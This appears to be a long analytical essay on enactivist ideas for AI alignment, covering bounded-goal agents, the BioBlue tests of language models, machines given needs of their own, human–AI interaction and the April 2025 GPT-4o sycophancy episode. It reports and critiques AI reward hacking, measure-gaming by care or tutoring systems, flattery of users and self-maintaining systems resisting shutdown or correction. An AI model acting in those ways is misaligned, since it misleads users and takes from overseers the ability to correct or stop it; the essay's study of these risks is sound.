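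With the squared-deviation formula, the agent instead chooses the plan that always brings 6 units. That plan has a reward of zero, while both results of the coin toss are 4 units from the target, which gives the toss an expected reward of −16. An agent with this reward will use extra resources to make the result more certain. An aspiration-based agent has no such incentive. If its target is an average of between 99 and 101 paperclips, a 1% chance that one of 100 is missing leaves the average at 99.99, which is still within the target, so the agent has no reason to count again.

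This answers the objection about certainty but not the one about the helper. An unrestrained copy that guards the bin would also keep the expected number of paperclips within the range, so the rule allows the agent to build one. Many plans will usually meet a modest target, and some may be disastrous in ways the target does not measure.

The designer therefore needs a second rule for choosing among the acceptable plans. The agent could prefer the plan that changes the world least, but if it minimised change as far as possible, it would be maximising again, with a new proxy that might be just as flawed. It could instead choose at random, but then it would sometimes pick a dangerous plan. A compromise is to stay close to a familiar way of doing the task, which resembles the weaker optimisation that Marklund and colleagues recommend. This could work well where people already have a safe method,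 though it would limit how far the agent could improve on it.

### Language models that stop balancing

These arguments assume that an agent acts on the goals its designer gives it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded goals over many steps. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run.

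| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One homeostatic goal | Keep a variable near its target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two homeostatic goals | Do the same for two independent variables | Both models often pushed one variable far above its target |
| Diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, each of which brings less reward the more it has received | Both models often gave everything to one goal |
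| Sustainability | Harvest a crop that regrows faster if more of it remains | GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

In the task with two homeostatic goals, each variable had a target of 100. At every step, the model received the values of both variables and the rewards for its last action, then chose how much of each resource to consume. Consumption could only raise a variable, so the correct response to an excess was to wait.

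In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets for the first few steps, but then began to consume too much of the second resource. It took 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25 and 30 units in the next three steps. It kept increasing the amount in this way, with a few interruptions, and took 325 units at step 99, which left the second variable 10,984 above its target. The model was still regulating the first variable precisely. That variable was 6 below its target after step 99, and the model took exactly 6 units of the first resource at step 100.

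Other runs failed more gradually. In one, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, but then the second variable began to climb and finished 227 above its target. In another, the second variable was 48 above its target at step 62. The model mostly waited while the excess fell to 31, but then it started consuming 5 units at a time, and the variable ended 131 above its target.

The task with diminishing returns produced a similar collapse. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its 10 units fairly evenly, but by step 11 it was giving all of them to the first goal. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. Performance improved when the instructions included a hint that balancing the goals was beneficial. Even with this hint, GPT-4o mini in one run went from an equal split to giving everything to one goal within six steps.

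Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates because they wanted to illustrate the kinds of failure, not rank models. Pihlakas and colleagues say that some runs succeeded to the end, but models that started to run away usually did not recover. They say averaging the runs would hide this pattern, since the failures begin at different steps and the models favour different goals. That is a good reason not to average the variables, but a count of failed runs would avoid this problem, and readers need one to judge how common the failures are. The two models tested are also far weaker than today's, so the results do not show whether current models behave the same way.

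The researchers considered several explanations. One is that the models maximise by default when they are uncertain. Another is that their training combined objectives in a sum with fixed weights, which can favour extremes. If a unit is worth 1 point for one goal and 1.01 for the other, the best plan is to put every unit into the second. A third possibility is that long repetition shifts a model's internal state, somewhat as boredom or fatigue affects people. Finally, the models may have copied their own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. The 2026 revision of *BioBlue* proposes this last explanation but does not explain why the runaway behaviour occurs only with several goals.

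The details of the first run fit the idea of copying. A language model is trained to continue patterns in text, and 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy pattern to continue. The first explanation fits less well, at least if it means that the model was maximising its reward. The model was instructed to aim for the best rewards, and these fell as the variable rose further above its target, so a competent reward maximiser would have kept both variables near their targets. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (2025), Pihlakas notes that the models carried on even when their rewards had become negative.

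The failures in *BioBlue* therefore differ from that of the CoastRunners boat, which got a high score by doing the wrong thing. In *BioBlue*, the reward described the intended behaviour well, but the models did not behave that way. An agent can fail to acquire a bounded norm even when its designer chooses a bounded success criterion and explains it to the agent.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) provides some independent evidence that repetition goes with failure. The more often a language model repeated sequences of three or more actions within a trial, the less it succeeded (a correlation of −0.69). Moderate errors in what the model observed made it repeat itself less. But the correlation does not show that repetition caused the failures, because a model that is already stuck may try the same thing again. Repeating a sequence of actions also differs from taking ever larger amounts of something.

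Pihlakas suggests showing the model only the current state, with no record of its earlier actions, which could help to separate the explanations for the *BioBlue* results. The model would still have all the information it needs to work out the best action. If it then kept both variables near their targets, this would suggest that it had been copying its earlier actions. If it still pushed one variable upwards, copying could not be the whole explanation, although Pihlakas points out that a model might infer from a very high value that it had been consuming too much and continue to do so.

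## Should an AI system have needs of its own?

The models in *BioBlue* faced no consequences when the variables they were told to keep in balance grew out of control. An enactivist could argue that this is why the instruction had so little effect on them. In the strong enactive programme, an agent's norms must arise from its own self-maintenance, so designers would instead build machines that could be harmed by their own failures. Some researchers think such machines would also be easier to trust, because they would have more in common with people.

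### Sharing what is relevant

An AI told to solve climate change might do it by getting rid of people. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, blames dangers of this kind on a mismatch in what is relevant to AI and to humans. Most researchers try to correct the mismatch by specifying the goal better. Cannon would change what kind of thing the AI is, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

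1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to an entity depends on the kind of being it is.
3. So what an entity values depends on the kind of being it is.
4. Beings of similar kinds have similar values.
5. So an AI that was similar in kind to humans would share human values.

Similarity here would include a precarious living body in a particular place, social surroundings, and tools that extend what the body can do.

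Step 4 is the weakest. It does not follow from step 3, because values may depend on other things as well as on the kind of being that holds them. Cannon concedes that similarity guarantees nothing, since humans are very alike and have still built nuclear weapons to use on one another. Shared needs can also lead to conflict. Two people stranded with one bottle of water might fight over it precisely because they agree about what is relevant. A machine that needed electricity as badly as we do would understand a power shortage very well, but it would also compete with us for the electricity.

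Cannon's more modest claim is that a similar being would see the same problem, even if it preferred another solution. But people need an AI to act on what is relevant to them, which is different from those things being relevant to the AI. A vet can treat a snake without sharing its needs. Language models already pass demanding tests of common sense without having any needs. According to *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), Froese, who co-wrote the enactive design principles, now argues that leading language models are a non-biological form of sense-making. If he is right, things can be relevant to a system that has no living body.

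Cannon also notices a cost. The more an AI resembled us, the more it would lose the advantages of a tireless machine.

### Machines that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They would build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin would threaten the parts inside and the robot would detect the cut.

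They argue that in organisms with minds, feelings reflect how well the body is staying within the limits it needs to survive. A machine that was vulnerable and sensed its own condition could, in their view, have an equivalent of feelings, which would give it a reason to care about what it does. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and their claim that an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's would make it ethical and sociable.

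The second step is contentious, but even if we grant it, the third needs a link that vulnerability does not supply, since a machine can have needs without it. Naoto Yoshida and Man later tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) by simulating two agents whose energy was either high or low. At each time step, high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low. Only one agent had food, and it could either eat or pass food to its partner. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, its reward was the fall in its drive, which was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3 when it was low.

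Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. The table shows the expected drives one step later. It also shows the combined drive that Yoshida and Man used in some runs, which is the agent's own drive plus half its partner's.

| Action | Own drive | Partner's drive | Combined drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Pass food | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

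An agent that regulates only itself should eat, because passing food to its partner exposes it to a small risk of running low. An agent whose drive also includes its partner's should pass the food. The simulated agents learned to behave this way. Seeing the partner's energy made no difference to agents without this combined drive. Agents with the combined drive gave food indiscriminately if they could not see their partner's energy. If they could see it, they gave more often when the partner was low.

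Having its own needs did help an agent understand its partner's. In another experiment, the agent saw only an outward sign of its partner's energy, similar to a facial expression. It learned how its own expressions related to its own energy and used this to infer its partner's energy. In a version where the agent had to carry the food across a grid, pairs in which it could make this inference lasted over 2,600 steps on average if it also shared its partner's drive, but only about 350 if it didn't. The method worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way, which a robot and a hospital patient would not.

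So having needs let these agents recognise need in others but gave them no reason to relieve it. That reason came from the weight of one half, which the experimenters chose. In the table's example, any weight below 0.1 would have left the partner hungry. The weight is a norm written by a designer, which the strong programme was supposed to avoid.

One could object that the agent with the food had no use for its hungry partner. Yoshida and Man also ran a version in which either agent could have an accident and then be unable to move until the other fed it. This gave each agent a selfish reason to keep the other alive, but agents without the combined drive still did not learn to help. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the discount rate of 0.99 reduced a reward 500 steps away to less than 1% of its value. The agents therefore gave too little weight to being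 rescued in the future for this to be a fair test of whether self-interest can lead to helping.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, rely on longer time horizons. They argue that a mortal agent in an uncertain world does best by keeping many future options open, which is long-term empowerment, and that other agents can greatly enlarge those options. They also consider the boundary of the self negotiable, so an agent may come to treat whatever reliably coordinates with it as part of itself, and therefore look after it.

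This gives an agent a reason to care for useful and predictable partners. The argument is least reassuring for care of the elderly, which Christov-Moore and colleagues mention as a use for such machines. A patient with advanced dementia does not coordinate reliably with anyone and will not give a robot more future options. People look after such patients anyway, and a theory of trustworthy care has to explain why a robot would.

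### Kiefer on simulated agents

Alex Kiefer, another of the co-authors, makes a more radical case for living machines. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, asks what it would take for an AI to value anything at all, on the grounds that it cannot share our values otherwise. The argument can be put like this:

1. An AI can share human values only if it values something.
2. To value something, an agent needs motivation that originates in the agent itself.
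3. Such motivation exists only where an agent's thinking is inseparable from its physical activity, so that random fluctuations in the body help to generate what it does.
4. Digital computers suppress these fluctuations so that they can follow a program exactly.
5. So an agent simulated on a digital computer values nothing and cannot share human values.

Kiefer treats reward hacking as a symptom of this condition. A cleaning robot that is rewarded when it registers no mess may learn not to look at messy rooms. A person who takes a drug for pleasure does something similar, but has other motives that can count against it, whereas the robot has no possible grounds for doing anything else. Giving the robot set points would not fix this. Kiefer allows that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, but thinks both lack living things' ability to alter their own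 deepest drives.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Kiefer mentions that a computer could take its random numbers from physical noise instead of a program, as a first step towards the right kind of machine. Suppose we did this to the cleaning robot. It would choose each action with the same probability as before, and would still look away from the mess. Kiefer could reply that in a living thing the variability pervades the whole system. Even if so, we would need evidence that pervasive noise changes what an agent pursues, and the paper offers mainly analogies.

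Reward hacking is not evidence that an AI system should have needs of its own, because the gap between a proxy and the intended result is a simpler explanation. That gap also explains human addiction. Digital agents also don't always pursue their reward. The simulated mice that ran to the corner of the maze had learned to want, or at least to head for, something other than the reward.

Kiefer claims only that this kind of motivation is necessary for alignment, and admits that plankton would count as deeply aligned with human beings. To explain moral conduct, Kiefer appeals to a wider sense of self. On this view, the basic tendency of life is towards change and variety, measured as entropy, and each organism is a temporary form of that tendency. Selfishness is something life has learned. Preserving one's own structure above all else is characteristic of cancer, and Buddhists and Stoics admire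 people who can let go of that aim.

An agent with this outlook might accept being switched off. It is much less clear that it would look after anyone, since an agent that is not attached to its own form need not be attached to ours. Kiefer's example of life at its most elementary is a fire, which will burn a house as readily as a log. The wider self is also hard to reconcile with the enactive case for needs, because it is odd to build a machine whose every norm comes from keeping itself going if the moral ideal is to let go of oneself.

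### Self-maintenance and the off switch

If being switched off lies outside an adaptive system's viability set, the system's organisation requires it to resist shutdown, even without any fault in its training.

A reward maximiser may resist being switched off for a different reason. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Cannon, points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot built to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on only because it must be running to fetch it. Russell proposes to remove that reason by making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they treat a person reaching for the switch as information about what that person wants. A system that maintains itself for its own sake has no further purpose that a designer could adjust in this way.

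Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share our priorities. They give no evidence for either comparison. They also expect mortal agents to learn a general caution about irreversible actions, which would be valuable in a powerful machine. But by their definition death is the most irreversible event, so this caution would apply fully to the agent's own permanent shutdown.

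Industry is moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The company intends the draft to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows yet how well models will follow it. The ban on resisting shutdown is a small demand on a language model, which has no self-maintenance for it to conflict with. For a self-maintaining system, the ban would contradict the source of all its other norms, which is the need to maintain itself.

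Self-production and acceptance of shutdown can coexist, however. The cells of the human body produce themselves, but they also destroy themselves when they receive certain chemical signals, because natural selection favoured bodies whose cells responded to those signals. This arrangement took a very long history of selection to develop, and its failure can cause cancer. A more modest measure would be to make a pause harmless, as it is for a seed or a hibernating animal. That would let people interrupt the system, but not delete it or change its norms.

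Taken strictly, the autonomy principle means that a designer cannot correct goals they find unsuitable without turning them into imposed ones. Dog breeding shows that indirect influence can be effective. Breeders never specified a dog's norms, but by choosing which animals bred, they produced companions with needs of their own that mostly suit people. Breeders could also tolerate failures, because a badly behaved dog is weaker than a group of people and cannot copy itself.

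### Creating something that can fare badly

If the strong programme succeeded, engineers would create machines, probably in large numbers, for which things could go badly. Testing how such a machine copes with scarcity would mean depriving it of something it needs. Better arguments that it has a real stake in events would also strengthen the objection to treating it as equipment.

How serious this is depends on whether having needs is enough to make something matter morally. Enactivists hold that things go well or badly for a bacterium, yet few people think it wrong to kill one. Many philosophers would say that harm to a creature matters for its own sake only if the creature can feel. On that view, a machine that merely maintained itself would raise little concern, but Man and Damasio's robots would raise more, because they are supposed to have equivalents of feeling. If these robots do feel,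 their designers have made something that can suffer, but if they feel nothing, "Feel empathy" is only a metaphor and cannot serve the purpose Man and Damasio give it.

Present systems are a long way from having needs of their own. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* describes an agent with simulated health, damage and death that learns to use language through social experience that affects its simulated body. The agent operates in a single scripted environment, and the hardware that runs it is not exposed to open-ended decay. The earlier doubts about whether a simulated cell has anything at stake also apply to this agent.

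Kiefer sees a moral reason in favour of machines that can value things. If machines ever displaced living things, such machines would at least prevent the disaster of a future in which nothing valued anything. This reason concerns what might succeed us and doesn't support giving needs to a care robot or a coding agent. Kiefer also recommends creating complex synthetic life only very cautiously and for extremely good reasons.

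Giving an AI system needs would also make it harder to control, partly for ethical reasons. The system might resist being switched off, and its operators might hesitate to switch it off because they had moral obligations to it. At present, an operator who suspects a fault can stop a program without wronging it.

### Making a system depend on the people it serves

Designers can stop well short of the strong programme. *Interoceptive machine framework*, for example, uses internal variables only as engineered stand-ins for needs, and accepts that artificial systems have no existential concern. A bolder compromise would make a system's continued operation depend on its users' welfare. A care robot might charge its battery only while its patient was comfortable, much as one of Di Paolo's robots charged only by approaching lights.

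The robot would need some way of detecting comfort, and it could then remove the signs of discomfort without treating the cause. Suppose a patient's visible distress adds 3 units to the robot's drive. Treating the cause takes 2 units of effort and giving a sedative takes 1, and either removes the visible distress, so the robot does better with the sedative. Yoshida and Man's agents could not have discovered this, because the link between a partner's energy and its expression was fixed and feeding was the only way to change that expression.

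An AI system that benefits from meeting a need can game even an accurate measure of that need by prolonging it. A tutoring system that gains 5 units of energy per lesson would gain 50 from a student who learned fractions in ten lessons and 100 from one who took twenty. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) uses the term *pathogenic vulnerability* for this kind of harm, in which a response meant to relieve someone's vulnerability creates more of it. The paper discusses AI systems that use the language of care, and such a system would be well placed to cause this harm if its survival depended on being needed.

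A designer could give the tutor the resources it needs to run according to the results of a test that someone else sets a month after the lessons end. This is a sensible repair, but the resources then work much like an ordinary reward for a result the designer has chosen, except that the tutor shuts down if it gets too little. That difference is no advantage, because a system close to the edge of its viability set has a strong incentive to cheat to keep running, whereas a reward learner that is doing badly just has a low score.

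Dependence of this kind exists in nature, and it works only partly. Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer the larger fish's protective mucus and sometimes take a bite of it. They mostly stick to parasites because the larger fish can chase them or swim off to another cleaner. People would need the same freedom to leave a system that depended on them. But if the system were truly precarious, leaving might kill it, and some users would stay for that reason alone.

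## Regulating the interaction between people and AI systems

A second group of researchers influenced by enactivism tries to regulate the interaction between a person and a machine instead of building autonomous machines. The person already has needs, so these researchers don't have to solve the hard problem of enactive AI first. They still need an account of how an interaction can go well or badly, which they take from enactive work on how people interact with one another.

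### Participatory sense-making

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argue in *Participatory Sense-Making* that an interaction can keep itself going even when both parties want it to end. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they choose the same side, so they both step back and block each other again. Each mirrored step leaves them face to face, and in a tight space this makes another mirrored step more likely. The pattern breaks when one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

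They define a social interaction as a coupling that at least two autonomous agents regulate. The coupling must form a self-sustaining pattern while it lasts, and it must not destroy any participant's autonomy, though it may widen or narrow the scope of that autonomy. People at a crowded bus stop warm one another, but this is not a social interaction because they do not regulate the exchange of heat. Dancing is a social interaction because both partners regulate it, including the one who follows. It would stop being one if she let the leader carry her about like a doll.

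*Participatory sense-making* occurs when this kind of coordination changes what things mean to the people involved, or produces meanings that neither would have reached alone. In one of De Jaegher and Di Paolo's examples, a woman on a video call praises a presentation. She mistakes a delay on the line for disagreement and adds, "If you're into that kind of work." The other speaker, who may have liked the presentation just as much, then gives a lukewarm reply, so the delay has affected the opinions that both people express.

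The corridor example is weaker evidence that an interaction has its own autonomy. Two people with the same habit of stepping aside would block each other in a narrow space, and we could explain this by the habit and the space alone. Showing that coupling does something the individuals cannot do requires a task that they can complete only together.

### The perceptual crossing experiment

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published such an experiment in 2009, and two of them describe it again in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012). Ten pairs of blindfolded people sat in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move a cursor along a line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the cursor touched an object, small pins pressed against a finger of the person's free hand. There were three things to find, all 4 pixels wide:

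- the partner's cursor. When the two cursors met, both people felt it.
- a fixed object.
- a "shadow" that stayed 50 pixels from the partner's cursor and copied its movements exactly. The partner felt nothing when someone touched the shadow.

The participants had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner. They knew that one object moved, but the experimenters did not explain how its movements related to the partner's.

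| | Partner's cursor | Shadow | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of all clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks were correct, but a touch from the partner was no more likely to lead to a click than a touch from the shadow (bottom row). The participants could tell moving things from the fixed object, but apparently couldn't tell the partner from the shadow. Of their clicks on moving things, 74% followed contact with the partner. Clicking at random on moving things would have given 78%, because 52 of every 67 such touches came from the partner.

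The participants succeeded because they touched their partners much more often than the shadows. People who felt something tended to reverse direction to feel it again. When two cursors met, both people turned back, so they kept crossing each other. When one person turned back to examine a shadow, the partner felt nothing and soon moved on, taking the shadow with them and ending the contact. The participants could not tell partners from shadows by what they felt, so their success depended on this coupling between their movements.

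This is good evidence that coupling can produce a result that no individual produces alone, although the result depended on each person's habit of turning back. The experiment had only ten pairs and the figures for the shadow varied widely, so a slight ability to recognise the partner could have gone unnoticed. In a follow-up experiment, Lenay and Stewart gave each kind of object its own sound and asked 20 people to work out which sound belonged to their partner. They were right in 65% of cases in the first session and 85% in the fourth. Individuals can therefore learn to use the stability of an interaction as a clue to who is there.

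This explanation doesn't require the participants to have a metabolism or anything at stake. Two simple robots that turned back at every touch should also keep crossing each other. The experiment therefore supports designing interactions as well as individual machines, but it does not show that an interaction has norms.

### Machines that develop with people

In *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*, De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009) apply participatory sense-making to machines. They treat enaction only as a metaphor for AI, because they think first-hand experience is probably out of reach for a machine and the idea may be absurd. They build on Froese and Ziemke's design principles but object that these neglect how the environment changes. For example, people who cross a field wear a path into it, and the path then affects where they walk. De Loor and colleagues therefore add an *irreversibility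 principle*, which requires the agent to regulate its coupling with an environment that it modifies, in some ways permanently.

They criticise Di Paolo's light-seeking robot on these grounds. If someone swapped its sensors, waited for it to recover and then swapped them back, its network should in theory return to its original state, so the robot would have learned nothing from the experience. The robot that Santos and colleagues described a year later is a partial counterexample, because it eventually coped with both sensor arrangements without readjusting. But it did not make any lasting change to its surroundings, so it would not satisfy the new principle either.

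An agent in a changing world has a lot to learn during its lifetime. De Loor and colleagues doubt that artificial evolution can prepare it for this, because evolution selects complete agents ready to perform a task. They propose that people should guide the agent as it develops, much as animals with greater cognitive capacities tend to need more guidance when young. They suggest reinforcement learning and imitation as possible methods, so reward would remain part of the training.

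Other machines could also provide a changing environment, but De Loor and colleagues want people involved so that the machine's behaviour is meaningful to humans. Two machines that developed only with each other might behave in ways that were intricate and well organised but meaningless to everyone else. If the machine's development depended on a person's responses, the two might settle on patterns that made sense to the person. This aim is more modest than Cannon's hope that a machine similar to us would share our values, since it requires only a shared history of interaction.

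To judge the result, De Loor and colleagues suggest a *presence test*, an enactive counterpart to the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In the presence test, a person interacts with the machine through movement and reports whether they feel its presence, which it conveys by resisting their actions. The perceptual crossing experiment gives a reason to distrust this test, because participants clicked on the shadow at least as readily as on the partner, although the shadow could not sense them. A longer encounter would expose the shadow, which soon moves away, but not a chatbot, which answers every message. Lenay and Stewart suggest that people recognise another subject as something that stays present but resists exact prediction, and a chatbot does both.

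De Loor and colleagues set out a research programme rather than a finished machine. They note that one promising learning method needed hundreds of simulated steps for a simple foraging task, a serious drawback if a person has to guide the learner in real time. A more recent system, *AI Drawing Partner* (2025), applies participatory sense-making to drawing with a person and measures how the two collaborators' contributions are coupled. But *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) observes that many such enactive ideas have been hard to model or build into a working AI system.

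### What an enactive interface would change

Designers of ordinary software can use these ideas without building a machine that develops. In *Design for Autonomy* (2025), Gambarotto, Potapov and Sachs take this approach to human–computer interaction. They question the division between "scientific" enactivism, which makes enactive concepts something researchers can study, and "utopian" enactivism, a broad philosophy of nature.

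Researchers often explain people's sense of being in control by how well the result of an action matches what they expected. In *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, Hila (2025) objects that this cannot distinguish purposeful work from "doom scrolling", in which every swipe does what the user expects. Hila proposes an enactive alternative, which is to ask whether people are emotionally engaged and are directing their attention towards their own goals.

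Hila proposes that software should help people take breaks, because they have bodies and social lives to maintain as well as a task to finish. A writing assistant could recommend a break when it detects long pauses or repeated errors. Hila also proposes giving users more control as their skill grows. A virtual sculpting program could start with basic shapes and add advanced tools later, and a writing assistant could let the user choose between pausing after each suggestion and brainstorming quickly. Hila also wants the user to remain the author. In an art program, the user would start the work, adjust how much the AI contributes and have a record of the choices made.

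Hila applies the same idea to chatbots by comparing two people who need to write an essay. One has the chatbot write it and makes minor edits, while the other asks for ideas and then writes it alone. Both may get the result they expected, but only the second has decided most of what to say. A chatbot designed on this principle might first offer questions or an outline, and write a full draft only if the user still wanted one.

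Hila derives these proposals from theory and does not report testing them on users. Testing matters for the break reminder, for example, because a writer who pauses for five minutes may be tired or thinking hard, and an interruption would help only if the writer is tired. Some companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to leave out such reminders.

*Personal Autonomy and (Digital) Technology* explains how an interface can do lasting harm. A person's autonomy depends on a network of habits, and technologies affect that network by favouring some habits over others. The paper's examples include "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Suppose a subscription takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. The company has made a habit easy to sustain and hard to interrupt. A small change to the interface, making it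 as easy to cancel as to subscribe, would let users regulate the relationship for themselves.

### Do language models make sense of anything?

By De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, a conversation with a chatbot is a social interaction only if the chatbot is an autonomous agent. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) deny that language models are agents. They were replying to Yildirim and Paul, who had argued that the models have "instrumental knowledge" because they produce appropriate outputs and seem to infer the structure of a task. Goddu and colleagues object that this argument treats models as agents, and they also dispute what it implies about causal understanding.

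Rafiee and Sutton argue that a system that has learned the usual order of a traffic light's colours can predict the next one. But if the light breaks down, the system will not know from this how to find the fault or stop the traffic, because it has not learned how to change what happens. They add that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without external signals.

The best reply is that this describes a model that only predicts, whereas developers now build language models into agents that work with tools for many hours. Suppose a program crashes every night at midnight. At noon, an agent can set the computer's clock to midnight and see whether the program crashes. If it doesn't, the agent can rule out the clock and try running the nightly backup at noon. The agent is finding out what would change the outcome, which the traffic-light predictor could not do. It does rely on an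 external signal, whether the program crashes, but people also rely on external signals, as a cook does when tasting the soup.

This reply defeats the argument about causal understanding, at least for agents of this kind. The agent still has no stake in the outcome, so the reply will not persuade enactivists who think sense-making requires one. Froese, however, now counts leading language models as sense-makers.

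Chatbot designers can leave this question open, because a chatbot can affect its user's thinking whether or not anything matters to it. The delay on the video line changed what two people said about a presentation, although it did not make sense of anything, and a chatbot can have a far greater effect. If the chatbot isn't an agent, the user and the developer have to do all the regulating.

### The flattering model of April 2025

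On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version was so sycophantic that it endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had been "overly flattering or agreeable".

OpenAI trains its models partly on signals from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". The programmer Simon Willison called the statement "relatively thin" (Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). The statement does not establish how much of the flattery came from users' ratings and how much from other changes to the model's personality, but by the company's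 account, rewarding approval was part of the cause.

A thumbs-up is an imperfect proxy for helpfulness because people sometimes approve of replies that do not help them. Rating replies one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a user thinks a business plan has a 40% chance of success, which is about right. The model always sounds 10 points more confident than the user, and after each reply the user moves halfway towards the model's view. The user's confidence rises by 5 points per exchange and reaches 90% after ten. Each reply is 10 points above the user's latest estimate, so someone who compared it only with the previous message would not see the error growing.

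The drift comes from the coupling, like the mirrored steps in the corridor. It would not occur if the model kept to its own estimate of 40%, or if the user ignored the model. To regulate this interaction, the system would have to detect that the user's confidence was rising without new evidence, then change how it responded. If it began giving its own estimate when the user had reached 55%, the user would move to 47.5% after one reply and to about 44% after two. Too little agreement would also be harmful, since a model that found fault with everything could talk people out of good plans. The aim would be to keep agreement within a range and act on a trend before it went too far.

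Developers could still use reward to train such a system, for example by scoring whole conversations for unjustified drift. Success would then mean regulating the interaction well rather than gaining approval, but training would still maximise a number.

OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. Counting satisfaction over a longer period should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it still rewards approval, and some people stay happy with flattery for years. A later change may matter more. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test for personality problems as it would for any safety risk. If failing such a test blocks a release, the test acts as a constraint that no amount of approval can override.

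### Who sets the standard

Even if enactivists are right that an interaction can sustain itself, its persistence does not show that it is good for the people in it. The people in the corridor were stuck in a pattern neither wanted, and a flattering conversation may last longer than an honest one. De Jaegher and Di Paolo require that an interaction not destroy anyone's autonomy. This rules out the worst cases but allows the scope of that autonomy to shrink, so an interaction in which someone asks a chatbot about every decision could still meet the requirement.

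Letting users set the standard respects their own norms, but the interaction can change those norms. The user whose confidence has reached 90%, for example, may want even more encouragement. Choices people make before a conversation starts could be a better guide, much as a writer might ask a friend to be blunt before handing over a manuscript.

In April 2025, OpenAI decided what standard its model should meet. The company wrote the model's guidelines, chose which feedback to use in training and decided when to withdraw the update that made the model flatter users. Users influenced that last decision by complaining, but only because the flattery was obvious. A subtler version might have stayed in use.

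Outsiders could check the company's choices. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations of generative AI should trace how models, people and institutions influence one another, and should describe whose values a system puts into practice without prescribing which values it ought to have. Users could learn from such an evaluation what standard a company had chosen, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was good. A grieving person and an inventor with a doubtful plan may need very different amounts of agreement from the same model, so a single range for everyone would probably be wrong for one of them.

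## How such systems could be specified and tested

Whoever sets the standard for a system, an engineer has to write it down and test the system against it. Enactive researchers have done little of either. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that their paper doesn't put enactive ideas into practice. They end by asking what self-maintenance means for a machine, what counts as a body, and which benchmarks would measure "skillful engagement" rather than the reproduction of patterns.

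### What a machine could maintain, and with what body

Rafiee and Sutton suggest that a machine could maintain its battery charge, its hardware or its learned competence. A robot that helps an elderly man at home could easily measure its battery charge, but it could keep the charge high by never leaving the charger. It could protect its hardware by slowing down when a joint overheats, though it would still need people to replace the joint. Learned competence comes closest to the enactive idea of a self-sustaining habit, because neural networks that go on learning can lose old skills as they acquire new ones, so the robot might have to practise opening the fridge to keep that skill. Competence is also the hardest of the three to monitor, since the robot would have to keep testing every skill.

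The question about bodies is difficult because enactivists give the body two roles. It determines what an agent can do and therefore what it can perceive, and it is also what a self-producing system produces. Tools can play the first role for software. An agent that loses its web browser, for example, can no longer look up train times. But tools cannot play the second role, because they do not wear out and get rebuilt by the agent's own activity. A sensorimotor enactivist could therefore accept them as a kind of body, while a life-based enactivist could not.

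A benchmark for skilled engagement should break a pattern that the system has learned. A tester might jam the drawer where the man keeps his cups. A robot that had learned only the usual sequence would keep pulling the handle, but a more skilled one might look for the obstruction or find a cup elsewhere.

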